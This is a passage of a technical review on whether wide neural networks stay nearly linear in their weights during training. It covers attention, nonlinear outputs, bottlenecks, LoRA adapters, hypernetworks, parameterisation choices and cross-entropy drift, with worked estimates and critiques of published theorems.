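where $K$ is the kernel at the starting weights, $\mathcal{L}_t'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and the learning rate is 1. The activation functions need only have derivatives that grow no faster than a polynomial. The architecture, the data and the number of training steps stay fixed while the widths go to infinity, either together or in fixed ratios.

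Compared with the graph theorem of Zhu and colleagues, this result covers far more architectures but gives much less information about each. It gives no rate, so it cannot show whether a network becomes nearly linear at a width of 1,000 or a trillion. It describes the outputs along the path of one training algorithm, while the graph theorem bounds the curvature at every point in a ball, for any loss and any algorithm. Yang and Littwin's result also requires widths in fixed ratios, so it does not cover in-degrees as different as $m$ and $m^2$. They note that the method extends to momentum, weight decay and other changes to the optimiser, but that the kernel then generally changes from step to step.

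### Attention

Attention, the main component of the transformers behind current language models, lets each item, or token, in a sequence take in information from the others. Each token has three vectors of length $d$: a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the inner product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by $\sqrt d$. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values. Transformers run several such sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, in parallel.

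At first sight a large $d$ should be enough, since each score is a sum of $d$ terms. But a sequence of $T$ tokens has only $T^2$ scores, whatever the value of $d$. The weights that produce the queries and keys can affect the head's output only through these scores, and the softmax is nonlinear. The scores therefore act as a bottleneck. Suppose that an output neuron reads the result for one token. Its value is

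$$\sum_{b=1}^T p_b\, c_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the softmax weight on token $b$, and $c_b$ is a random number of order 1 that summarises that token's value vector. The second derivative of this sum with respect to the scores does not depend on $d$. Nor does the size of the scores' gradients with respect to the query and key weights. A single head therefore keeps a curvature of order 1 at any $d$.

In *Infinite attention*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) found the same obstacle by studying the distribution of outputs. At random starting weights, the outputs of ordinary wide layers approach a Gaussian distribution, and the standard derivations of the kernel rely on this. The output of a single attention head does not approach a Gaussian, because every coordinate is an average with the same random softmax weights, so the coordinates remain dependent however many there are. In a simulation with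 $d = 1{,}000$, the output of one head was clearly not Gaussian, while the output of 100 heads was close to it. They proved that the limit is Gaussian if the number of heads goes to infinity along with $d$.

This suggests that we should count heads. If $N$ independent heads add their outputs and the total is divided by $\sqrt N$, each head's curvature is multiplied by $1/\sqrt N$, just as each neuron's is in a two-layer network. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) puts the number of heads in practical models between 1 and 128. The factor is 0.25 for 16 heads and about 0.09 for 128. By this count, a transformer with an embedding dimension in the thousands may be no wider than a fully connected network with a few dozen neurons per layer.

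The other solution is to divide the scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. The random scores then shrink to zero as $d$ grows, which lets Tensor Programs handle transformers. However, as Hron and colleagues point out, when all the scores are zero the softmax gives every token the same weight, and attention reduces to averaging. Starting with identical query and key matrices avoids this, because each token then has a high score with itself. But the softmax weights are still fixed numbers in the limit, which makes the layer less expressive. The universality theorem therefore covers attention only in a form that differs from the standard one.

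More recent work has extended the theory but not settled the matter. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) keeps the attention scores random and uses many independent heads, so the kernel converges to a deterministic limit. The attention weights contribute to this limit, whereas their contribution was zero in an earlier analysis with a larger divisor. This is the same many-heads condition, applied to a shallow network.

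In fine-tuning, a pre-trained network does not start from independent random weights, so the cancellation of random signs is no longer guaranteed. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) nevertheless proves that the kernel stays stable during training for networks that include pre-trained transformer decoders, provided that the width and hidden dimension are large enough. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) does not require a constant kernel. It shows that the loss falls exponentially under gradient flow if the smallest eigenvalues of the attention layers' kernels do not come too close to zero. This condition is hard to guarantee before training, but one could check it numerically during training.

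*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) studies a simplified form of attention and reaches the opposite conclusion, that the model's internal representations change substantially during training. This matters in practice because several methods for estimating each training example's influence on a model's predictions assume that the first-order approximation holds throughout training. The paper finds that these influence estimates are two to nine times as malleable for attention as for standard ReLU networks.

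The negative result does not contradict the infinite-width theorems, which do not specify how wide a network must be, but it is more relevant to a transformer of realistic size. The small number of heads also supports it.

| Network | What to count | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Size of the previous layer | Hessian of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, in a fixed ball (Zhu and colleagues) | Fixed depth, smooth activations, largest in-degree polynomial in $m$ |
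| DenseNet | Total size of all earlier layers, with raw inputs noted separately | Same | Same |
| Sparse | Connections that remain | Same | Same, with random removal before training |
| Residual | Trained connections only | Same | Same |
| Convolutional | Channels × window, with growth from channels | Same | Same, and the number of positions that share a filter does not grow with $m$ |
| Recurrent | Hidden state plus input features | Kernel change of order $1/\sqrt n$ during training (Alemohammad and colleagues) | Gradient flow, positive definite kernel, fixed sequence length |
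| Attention, scores divided by $\sqrt d$ | Heads | Gaussian outputs at the starting weights (Hron and colleagues) | Number of heads and $d$ both go to infinity |
| Any Tensor Program, including attention with scores divided by $d$ | All widths together | Constant-kernel training in the limit, with no rate (Yang and Littwin) | Stochastic gradient descent, fixed number of steps, widths in fixed ratios |

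## Networks that stay nonlinear however wide they are

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues requires a linear output and large in-degrees, and a designer can easily break either condition. A curved output function keeps a network nonlinear at any width. Small in-degrees do so only sometimes, depending on how many neurons have them and whether those neurons depend on the same weights.

### A nonlinear output

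Take a wide network $f$ that is nearly linear in its weights, and apply a curved function $\phi$ to its output. The gradient of $\phi(f)$ is $\phi'(f)\nabla f$, and differentiating again gives the Hessian

$$\tilde H = \phi''(f)\, \nabla f\, \nabla f^T + \phi'(f)\, H.$$

The second term shrinks with width because $H$ does. The first term has norm $|\phi''(f)|\,\|\nabla f\|^2$, which doesn't shrink because $\|\nabla f\|$ stays of order 1 at any width. Width reduces curvature by averaging over many neurons, but $\phi$ is applied after that averaging.

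For example, let $\phi$ be tanh and $f$ be the two-layer tanh network with input 1, whose squared gradient norm is about 0.46. When $f = 1$, the second derivative of tanh is about −0.64, so the Hessian of $\phi(f)$ has norm about 0.3, whether the network has a hundred neurons or a billion.

The kernel changes too. Its diagonal entry for $\phi(f)$ is

$$\tilde K(x, x) = \phi'(f)^2\, K(x, x).$$

The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and 0.42 at one. If training moves $f$ from 0 to 1, the kernel entry therefore falls by about 82% at any width. The first-order approximation at the start of training gives an output of 1, but the true output is 0.76.

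Everything inside $\phi$ is still nearly linear, however. If we treat $\phi$ as part of the loss instead of part of the model, gradient flow on the squared loss gives

$$\frac{df_i}{dt} = -\sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, \phi'(f_j)\, \big(\phi(f_j) - y_j\big),$$

where $K$ is the nearly constant kernel of $f$. This equation is no longer linear, but it involves only one number per training example, and we can solve it numerically without following the weights. So before asking whether a network is nearly linear, we have to decide which quantity to call its output.

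A classifier usually computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. In a wide network with a linear last layer, the logits are nearly linear in the weights, but the probabilities are not. With two classes, the probability of the first is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the difference between the logits, and its slope with respect to $g$ is $p(1-p)$. As $g$ goes from 0 to 3, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.045. The kernel entry for the probability scales with the square of the slope, so it falls by 97%, while the kernel for $g$ hardly changes. Standard practice puts the softmax inside the cross-entropy loss, where it does not prevent the logits from being nearly linear, although long training under that loss can.

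Liu and colleagues tested this in 2020 on 60 synthetic data points, each a single number drawn from one of three clusters centred at −10, 0 and 10. Their networks had one hidden layer of 30 to $10^6$ ReLU neurons and three outputs. They compared a linear output, a softmax output, and an output passed through the gently curved swish function $z/(1 + e^{-0.1z})$. They trained each network until the loss was below $10^{-4}$, recorded the largest relative change in the kernel during training, and averaged the results over ten runs.

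With the linear output, the change in the kernel tended to zero as the width grew, but with softmax or swish it stayed large at every width.

Liu and colleagues trained one network with cross-entropy and measured two kernels during training, one for the linear outputs (the logits) and one for the softmax probabilities. Both kernels were computed from the same weights, so any difference between them must come from the softmax.

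The formulas above also predict how much the kernel changes. At a loss of $10^{-4}$, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, where the slopes of the softmax are close to zero. The kernel of the probabilities therefore almost vanishes by the end of training, a relative change of about 1 at any width. The change is smaller for swish. Raising its output from 0 to a target of 1 requires $f$ to reach about 1.83, which increases the kernel entry by about 40%.

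### Training on a nonlinear equation

The same problem can arise without an activation function on the output. For example, a physics-informed neural network learns to solve a differential equation. Its loss measures the residual, which is how far the network's output $u$ and its derivatives in space and time are from satisfying the equation.

For the heat equation, $\partial_t u = \partial_{xx} u$, the residual is $\partial_t u - \partial_{xx} u$. Both derivatives of a wide network are nearly linear in its weights, so their difference is too. For the inviscid Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the residual is $\partial_t u + u\, \partial_x u$, which contains a product. Writing $u_x$ for $\partial_x u$, the product adds

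$$\nabla u\, \nabla u_x^T + \nabla u_x\, \nabla u^T$$

to the Hessian of the residual. The norm of this matrix is at least the product of the lengths of the two gradients, so it doesn't shrink with width. The network is as linear as before, but the quantity that the loss penalises is not.

In *The Challenges of the Nonlinear Regime for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Bonfanti, Bruno and Cipriani (2024) studied physics-informed networks with one hidden layer in the NTK parameterisation. They proved that if the differential equation is a second-order polynomial in $u$ and its derivatives, as the Burgers and Navier–Stokes equations are, the Hessian norm of the residual stays above a positive constant in the infinite-width limit. They also showed that the residual's kernel changes during training, provided that training finds the solution.

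The residual's kernel also differs from that of an ordinary wide network before training starts. It depends on the initial values of $u$ and $u_x$, which are random at any width, so it remains random in the infinite-width limit.

Bonfanti and colleagues take the surviving curvature as a reason to use second-order training methods, but this inference is less secure than the theorems. The Hessian of the loss has one part built from gradients and another that contains the Hessian of the residual, and their method relies on the Gauss–Newton approximation, which drops the second part. If their method helps, it is more likely because it evens out the rates at which different patterns of error decay. They prove this effect too, and it also applies to linear equations.

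### A narrow layer

A bottleneck, or narrow layer, creates a nonlinear output in the middle of a network. The later layers compute a nonlinear function of the bottleneck's few values, and the earlier weights can affect the network's final output only through those values.

Suppose the bottleneck has $m_b$ neurons with values $h_1, \dots, h_{m_b}$ and no activation function, while the layers on either side are very wide. The output is $f = \phi(h_1, \dots, h_{m_b})$, where $\phi$ is the part of the network after the bottleneck. With respect to the weights before the bottleneck, the Hessian is

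$$\sum_{k,l} \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial h_k \partial h_l}\, \nabla h_k \nabla h_l^T \;+\; \sum_k \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial h_k}\, H_k,$$

which is the formula for a nonlinear output with several inputs to $\phi$ instead of one. Each $h_k$ sums over a wide layer, so its own Hessian $H_k$ is small and the second sum vanishes as the wide layers grow. The gradients $\nabla h_k$ are nearly perpendicular for the same reason. If their lengths are about 1, the norm of the first sum is about the norm of the matrix of second derivatives of $\phi$.

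We can estimate that norm when a layer of $m$ tanh neurons follows the bottleneck:

$$\phi(h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_{j=1}^m v_j \tanh(g_j), \qquad g_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m_b}} \sum_k a_{jk} h_k,$$

$$\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial h_k \partial h_l} = \frac{1}{m_b \sqrt m} \sum_{j=1}^m v_j \tanh''(g_j)\, a_{jk} a_{jl}.$$

The last sum has $m$ terms with random signs, so it is typically of order $\sqrt m$, which cancels the $\sqrt m$ in front. If the $g_j$ have a typical size of 1, each entry of the matrix is about $0.55/m_b$. A symmetric $m_b \times m_b$ matrix of random entries of size $s$ has norm about $2s\sqrt{m_b}$, so the curvature is about

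$$\frac{1.1}{\sqrt{m_b}}.$$

The estimate does not depend on the width $m$ of the other layers. A bottleneck of 100 neurons leaves a curvature of about 0.11, even if every other layer has a million neurons. This estimate shows that the curvature is of order $1/\sqrt{m_b}$, so the general upper bounds give the true rate for a bottleneck. The rate also agrees with the in-degree count, because every neuron in the layer after the bottleneck has in-degree $m_b$.

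For a bottleneck with a single neuron, Liu and colleagues proved a lower bound. Their network has three hidden layers, the middle one a single neuron without an activation function, and the other two use $\sigma(z) = \tfrac12 z^2$. Let $h$ be the value of the middle neuron, and let $p_j$ and $q_j$ be the weights into and out of neuron $j$ of the third hidden layer. The whole network then reduces to

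$$f = \tfrac12\, C h^2, \qquad C = \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_{j=1}^m q_j\, p_j^2.$$

The output is a parabola in $h$, and its curvature $C$ is random with standard deviation $\sqrt3$ at any width. The Hessian with respect to the weights that feed the bottleneck is $C\, \nabla h \nabla h^T$. For an input $x$, the squared length of $\nabla h$ approaches $\tfrac34 x^4$, so the Hessian's norm approaches $\tfrac34 |C| x^4$. The published bound has $x^2$ instead of $x^4$ because of an error in squaring the first layer's values, but this does not affect the conclusion. Since $C$ is occasionally close to zero, the theorem gives a lower bound proportional to $\delta^3$ that holds with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ in the wide limit.

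The theorem concerns any one point in a ball around the starting weights, but it cannot hold at all points simultaneously, because moving the weights by a distance of order 1 can make both $h$ and $C$ zero, and the whole Hessian vanishes there. The network is still nonlinear, since a linear function has zero curvature everywhere, including at the starting weights.

In the matching experiment, the two outer hidden layers had 10,000 neurons each, and the bottleneck width $m_b$ ranged from 3 to 1,000. The data were the same 60 points, and training again ran until the loss fell below $10^{-4}$. The kernel changed substantially when the bottleneck was narrow, and the change fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{m_b}$, which decreases by a factor of 18 over that range.

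This is good evidence that a bottleneck matters, but weaker evidence for the exact rate, because the formula given for the network omits the divisor $\sqrt{m_b}$ after the bottleneck. Without that divisor, widening the bottleneck in a network with ReLU activations also multiplies the output by $\sqrt{m_b}$, and a larger output scale can make training lazier by itself.

### A few neurons with few inputs

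A fully connected bottleneck reduces the in-degree of every neuron in the next layer. If only a few neurons have small in-degrees, the network may still become linear. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a network where two neurons have in-degree 1 and all the others beyond the first layer have large in-degrees.

To see how many such neurons a network can tolerate, take a neuron with $m$ inputs. Suppose $k$ of them have small in-degrees and Hessians of norm up to 1, while the rest have Hessians of norm up to $1/\sqrt m$. The random signs of the neuron's weights make the inherited curvature of order $\sqrt\nu$, where, apart from constants and logarithms,

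$$\nu \;\le\; \frac1m \Big( k \cdot 1^2 + (m - k) \cdot \frac1m \Big) \;\le\; \frac{k+1}{m}.$$

The curvature is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{(k+1)/m}$. The same counting argument also bounds the new and mixed parts. These depend on $S$, which measures how closely the input gradients align, and $k$ extra gradients of length 1 raise $S$ by at most $k$, even if they are all parallel.

An ordinary network without such neurons has the same bound if its width is $m/(k+1)$. For $m = 10{,}000$:

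| Inputs with small in-degree, $k$ | Bound on curvature | Width of an ordinary network with the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 3,333 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 99 |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 2 |

Two neurons with small in-degrees have little effect, but a hundred remove most of the benefit of width, even though they are only 1% of the inputs. The bound goes to zero as the network widens if the fraction $k/m$ of such neurons goes to zero, but it shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt m$ only if their number $k$ stays bounded.

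In the appendix that discusses this, Zhu and colleagues allow the number of such neurons to be $O(m)$. Taken literally, that would let half of the inputs be such neurons, and the bound would then stay at 0.71 at any width. The argument needs the stricter condition they state elsewhere, that such neurons be much fewer than the others. They also point out that a bottleneck layer breaks linearity because it affects a fixed fraction of all neurons.

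This tolerance also requires a sum over many neurons above the low in-degree ones. If the output neuron takes input from only three curved neurons, their curvature does not average out.

Zhu and colleagues also propose repairing bottleneck networks by adding trainable connections until almost all the affected neurons have large in-degrees. Suppose a bottleneck of 10 neurons lies between two layers of 10,000. Connecting each neuron after the bottleneck directly to the whole layer before the bottleneck raises its in-degree from 10 to 10,010. The divisor in the neuron's sum rises from about 3 to about 100, so the bottleneck's contribution shrinks by a factor of about 32.

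The repair makes the network nearly linear, but it does so by adding 100 million weights, which reduce the bottleneck's share of the variance of each sum to only about 0.1%. A fixed skip connection around the bottleneck would not have the same effect, because it adds a nearly linear term to the output but leaves the size of the curved term unchanged.

### Depthwise convolutions

An ordinary convolution reads every channel of the previous layer, so adding channels raises its in-degree. A depthwise convolution, common in image classifiers for phones, reads a window from only one channel. With a 3-by-3 window the in-degree is 9, and adding channels doesn't change it. A second convolution with a 1-by-1 window usually follows and mixes the channels.

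There appears to be no published result on whether such networks become linear, so this is an inference. They badly violate the in-degree condition, because every input to a mixing neuron has in-degree 9. But the bound $\sqrt{(k+1)/m}$ allows for the worst case, in which the low in-degree neurons all curve in the same direction. That should not happen here, because each depthwise neuron depends on the layers below only through its own channel, and the gradients of different channels are nearly perpendicular if the previous layer mixed many channels with independent random weights.

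When $C$ Hessians of order 1 act in perpendicular directions, the norm of the sum of their squares equals the norm of the largest square, and $\nu$ is of order $1/C$. The mixing neurons should then have a curvature of order $1/\sqrt C$, or about 0.06 for 256 channels. The depthwise neurons stay nonlinear, but the network as a whole should approach linearity as the number of channels grows. Some of these classifiers also reduce the channels to a few dozen between depthwise layers. This bottleneck probably limits linearity more than the depthwise filters do.

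A different design shows even more clearly that a network with small in-degrees need not be nonlinear. *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Deep Narrow Neural Networks* (2022) proves that convolutional networks with a fixed, small number of channels and a special initialisation match kernel regression as their depth goes to infinity. In one example, a network with only 12 channels in its intermediate layers classifies handwritten digits. The result depends on that initialisation and on extreme depth, so it provides little evidence about ordinary narrow networks.

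### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a standard way to fine-tune a large pre-trained model with few trainable parameters. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable product $BA$, where $A$ maps the $s$ inputs to $r$ numbers and $B$ maps these to the outputs. The rank $r$ is far smaller than either dimension of $W_0$.

The adapter is a linear bottleneck of width $r$. To apply the earlier argument, scale its output as $BAx/\sqrt{rs}$, in keeping with the NTK parameterisation. Let $u$ be the vector of sensitivities of the model's output to this layer, with length 1, and let the entries of $x$ have typical size 1. Then

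$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial B_{ik}\, \partial A_{kj}} = \frac{u_i\, x_j}{\sqrt{rs}},$$

if we ignore the curvature of the layers above, and the derivative is zero when the two weights belong to different values of $k$. The norm of this block is $\|u\| \|x\| / \sqrt{rs}$, or about $1/\sqrt r$. At rank 8 the curvature is about 0.35, and at rank 64 about 0.13, however large the frozen model is. The frozen weights do not help because they act like a fixed skip connection. This calculation is again an inference from bottleneck theory. Whether training notices the curvature also depends on how far $A$ and $B$ have to move.

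Published work mostly compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, in which all the weights train. LoRA usually starts with $B = 0$ and random $A$, so at first only $B$ has a nonzero gradient. For two layer inputs $x$ and $z$, the layer's contribution to the kernel is proportional to $(Ax)^T(Az)$, whereas under full fine-tuning it is proportional to $x^T z$. Multiplying by a random matrix roughly preserves inner products, with errors of order $1/\sqrt r$ relative to the lengths of the vectors. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) uses this to prove that LoRA of large enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, if full fine-tuning already behaves like kernel regression. Measurements in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) suggest that the fine-tuning parts of the two kernels differ only by a scalar factor.

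*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* compared kernel regression with full fine-tuning on 14 language tasks. It used RoBERTa-base, a pre-trained language model, with 16 or 64 training examples per class and a prompt that turned each task into filling in a missing word. Kernel regression came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and 8 of these consistently showed what the paper calls kernel behaviour. One clear failure was classifying questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon. With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 80.3% accuracy on this task and kernel regression reached 56.0%.

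The criteria for kernel behaviour were loose. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel had to stay below 2, so a kernel that doubled in size would pass. In the wide networks that Liu and colleagues study, the relative change goes to zero as width grows. The results show that a first-order approximation is often useful for fine-tuning on small datasets, but not that these models are nearly linear.

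The phrase "NTK regime" can also describe a model that is nonlinear in its trained weights. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, 2024) treats the model as linear in the change to the full weight matrix. LoRA writes that change as the product $BA$ and trains $A$ and $B$, so the model is quadratic in the trained weights. With $N$ training examples and $K$ outputs, full fine-tuning has a solution of some rank $r$ with $r(r+1)/2 \le KN$. For 1,000 examples and one output, $r$ is at most 44. LoRA with a rank of about $\sqrt N$ or more then has no spurious local minima, which are points where training could get stuck short of the best solution. If the model were linear in $A$ and $B$, a convex loss would have no spurious minima at any rank, and the theorem would be unnecessary.

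Little theory exists outside this regime. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) describes the existing analyses of LoRA's gradient-descent dynamics there as very specialised, limited to rank-one adapters or to tasks with a linear model or a single ReLU. So it is still unknown whether adapters of ordinary rank train like linear models.

### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork is a network whose outputs are the weights of a second network, called the primary network. For example, the hypernetwork may take an image as input and output the weights of a small network that maps pixel coordinates to colours. Training changes only the hypernetwork's weights. The primary network therefore acts as a nonlinear output function applied to the hypernetwork, and widening the hypernetwork alone should not make the combination linear in those weights.

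Littwin, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *On Infinite-Width Hypernetworks*, worked out how much nonlinearity remains. They expanded the change in the output after one training step into first-order, second-order and higher terms. For a hypernetwork of width $n$ and a primary network of fixed width with $H$ layers, the coefficient of the term of order $r$ behaves as

$$\mathcal K^{(r)} \sim \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \le H, \\ n^{H-r} & \text{if } r > H. \end{cases}$$

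With $H = 1$, only the linear term remains for large $n$, as in an ordinary wide network. With $H = 3$, the quadratic and cubic terms also remain, and the fourth-order term falls as $1/n$.

The cut-off is at $H$ because the primary network has $H$ weight matrices. The theorem covers ReLU activations, and as long as no ReLU switches on or off, the network multiplies its input by these matrices in turn. A very wide hypernetwork makes each matrix nearly linear in the trained weights. The product of $H$ linear functions is a polynomial of degree $H$, so terms up to that order remain.

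Widening both the hypernetwork and the primary network fixes this. Littwin and colleagues proved that the kernel at the starting weights then converges to a deterministic limit, and that its rate of change at the start of training goes to zero. The proof takes the hypernetwork's width to infinity first, then the primary network's. The result covers only the start of training, so it is weaker than a bound that holds throughout a ball around the starting weights. In simulations with two four-layer networks, the variance of a kernel entry over 100 random initializations went to zero only when both widths grew.

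They also trained hypernetworks to predict an image's rotation angle, using 10,000 images of digits or of CIFAR-10 objects. The hypernetwork always had four layers of width 200, and the primary network had three, six or eight layers of varying width. Wider primary networks trained faster and reached higher test accuracy, while deeper ones trained more slowly and reached lower accuracy. This fits the theorem, but narrow, deep ReLU networks are often hard to train for other reasons, and test accuracy does not measure curvature. The kernel simulations are better evidence that both networks must be wide.

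## Whether training stays where the linear approximation holds

Large in-degrees make a network nearly linear in a ball of fixed radius around its starting weights, but they do not keep the weights inside that ball during training. How far the weights move also depends on the scale of the output, the loss, any penalty on the weights and the learning rate. The results so far also assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.

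### Two conventions for the same network

Some apparent differences in scale change nothing. Suppose we replace every weight $w$ by $\bar w = s w$ and divide by $s$ inside the network, so that it computes the same function. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \bar w} = \frac{1}{s}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \bar w^2} = \frac{1}{s^2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w^2}.$$

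The kernel is a product of two gradients, so it changes by a factor of $1/s^2$, as the Hessian does. This is why Liu and colleagues found the same ratio of curvature to kernel with and without the divisor. The convention without the divisor, known as the LeCun parameterisation, has $s = 1/\sqrt m$.

For the two-layer tanh network with 10,000 neurons, input 1 and an initial error of 1, the two conventions compare as follows.

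| | NTK | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 0.46 | 4,600 |
| Hessian norm, at most | 0.0077 | 77 |
| Hessian norm divided by kernel | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Distance to cover | 1.47 | 0.0147 |
| Remainder, at most | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The LeCun learning rate must also be $m$ times smaller for gradient descent to follow the same path in both conventions. This is because a gradient step on $\bar w$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves $w$ as far as a step on $w$ itself with learning rate $\eta/s^2$.

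### Dividing the output by the width

Changing the scale of the output is different, because it changes the function. Dividing the sum over hidden neurons by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$ makes the distance to cover grow as fast as the curvature shrinks, as noted earlier. The distance is of order $\sqrt m$ and the Hessian norm of order $1/m$, so the remainder is of order

$$\frac1m \times (\sqrt m)^2 = 1.$$

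The network is even closer to linear than before in any ball of fixed radius. But its output hardly changes within that ball, so training has to move the weights outside it.

Divisors between the two extremes give intermediate results:

| Output divided by | Gradient norm | Distance to cover | Typical move per weight | Hessian norm | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt m$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |
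| $m^{3/4}$ | $m^{-1/4}$ | $m^{1/4}$ | $m^{-1/4}$ | $m^{-3/4}$ | $m^{-1/4}$ |
| $m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt m$ | $1$ | $1/m$ | $1$ |

With $m^{3/4}$, the network still trains like a linear model in the limit, but it takes far more neurons to get equally close. Extra width stops helping only at $m$. Huang and Deng note that the change from lazy training to feature learning can be sharp or gradual, depending on the model.

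In the tanh network, we can move the hidden weights along the starting gradient until the first-order approximation predicts that the output will rise by 0.5. With 10,000 neurons and a divisor of 100, no weight moves by more than about 0.011, and the true rise matches the prediction to within 0.0001. With the same width and a divisor of 10,000, some weights move by more than 1, and the true rise is about 0.42. With a million neurons and a divisor of a million, the true rise is still about 0.42.

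Those larger moves also change what the hidden neurons compute. A neuron whose weight starts near zero has a value near zero before the move and a value of magnitude about 0.79 after it. This change is feature learning, and here it comes from the same curvature that makes the linear approximation inaccurate.

The mean-field parameterisation divides the sum over neurons by $m$, and training moves the whole distribution of neurons. The maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, extends this idea to deep networks by scaling each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that the features in every layer change by order 1. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) explains that the two are equivalent for networks with one hidden layer.

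In 2021, Yang and Hu trained a network with one hidden layer to represent words as vectors, then tested the vectors on word analogies. In the infinite-width NTK limit, accuracy was close to zero. Each word had its own input, so its vector consisted of that input's weights, which training left at their random starting values. Under μP, accuracy was well above zero. Two networks with the same width and in-degrees can therefore differ in whether they learn useful features.

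### Small changes to many neurons

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that the contrast between lazy training and feature learning is too simple, because tiny changes in individual neurons add up across a layer. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on a sample of text and measured how far the last hidden layer moved from its starting values. The Euclidean distance was 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, while the largest change in any one neuron was about 0.10 and 0.14, respectively.

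These distances are hard to interpret without the layer's length, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt m$. In the NTK limit, the distance stays of order 1, so the relative change vanishes. The same applies to their theorem that the inner product between two inputs' hidden values changes during training at any width. That inner product is a sum over $m$ neurons and grows like $m$, but its change stays of order 1, so in the limit training leaves the angles between hidden vectors unchanged.

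The measurements also don't match the lazy limit. Dividing each distance by $\sqrt m$ gives a typical change per neuron of 0.049 at the smaller width and 0.061 at the larger one, whereas in the limit it should fall by a factor of 1.7 when the width triples. The networks probably learned features, perhaps because of the learning rate or the length of training, but that is not evidence that features change in the NTK limit.

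### Cross-entropy and endless training

Training under squared loss stops when the outputs reach their targets, but under cross-entropy with ordinary labels the weights keep moving, because no finite logits can fit those labels perfectly.

The escape is slow, however. Take a linear model with one training example whose label is 1. Let $z$ be its logit and $K$ its kernel value. Gradient flow gives

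$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{K}{1 + e^z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z + e^z = Kt + \text{constant}.$$

After a long time, $z$ is about $\log(Kt)$. The weights have moved about $z/\sqrt K$, so the radius grows without bound, but only logarithmically.

In the tanh network, going from a probability of 0.5 to 0.99 requires a logit of 4.6 and a distance of 6.8. A probability of 0.9999 requires a logit of 9.2 and a distance of 13.5. With 10,000 neurons, the worst-case remainder is 0.18 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.70 at 0.9999.

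It therefore matters whether we fix the stopping point and widen the network, or fix the width and keep training. Liu and colleagues did the first in the cross-entropy experiments described earlier, where the kernel of the logits settled as the width grew. They stopped training at a loss of $10^{-4}$, which corresponds to a logit of about 9.2 for two classes.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, took the other limit. They considered fully connected and residual ReLU networks that sort $n$ examples into two classes under gradient flow. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on those examples. They proved that at every finite width, some kernel entry eventually differs from its infinite-width value by at least

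$$\frac{\lambda_0}{2n^2}.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the kernel stayed close to its limit for all time. The limiting kernel matrix is provably positive definite, so the smallest eigenvalue of the actual kernel matrix would stay above some positive constant. Every training error would then go to zero, which forces every logit to infinity. In these networks, the kernel on the training points would then grow without bound, contradicting the assumption that it stayed close to a finite limit.

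If its kernel is positive definite, the linearised model can fit any labels on distinct inputs, so the data need not be linearly separable in the input space.

The bound is weak. With six training examples it is $\lambda_0/72$, and with 60,000 it is $\lambda_0$ divided by 7.2 billion. It shows that the kernel must eventually change, but the change could be too small to notice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the kernel goes to infinity, although their paper's title suggests that it does.

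Their experiments suggest that the change can be large. They trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 on six points around a circle, with alternating labels. Over 10,000 epochs, the outputs at all six points moved steadily outwards and the kernel moved far from its starting values. A four-layer network of width 500, trained for 100,000 epochs to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, showed the same growth at the three inputs they tracked. Most training runs are much shorter, so these experiments are better evidence of the drift's direction than of its usual size.

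### Penalties on the weights

To prevent this drift, Plenk and colleagues add the penalty $\tfrac12 \beta \|w - w_0\|^2$ to the loss. Gradient flow never raises the total, and the penalty is zero at the start, so if the starting loss is $C_0$ then

$$\tfrac12 \beta\, \|w - w_0\|^2 \le C_0, \qquad \|w - w_0\| \le \sqrt{2C_0/\beta}.$$

Neither $C_0$ nor $\beta$ grows with width, so training stays in a ball of fixed radius, and a wide enough network is nearly linear throughout that ball. The radius can be large because $C_0$ is a sum over training examples. With two classes and $\beta = 0.01$, the radius is about 12 for a single example and 1,200 for 10,000 examples. This simple bound is pessimistic, and the parameters may move much less.

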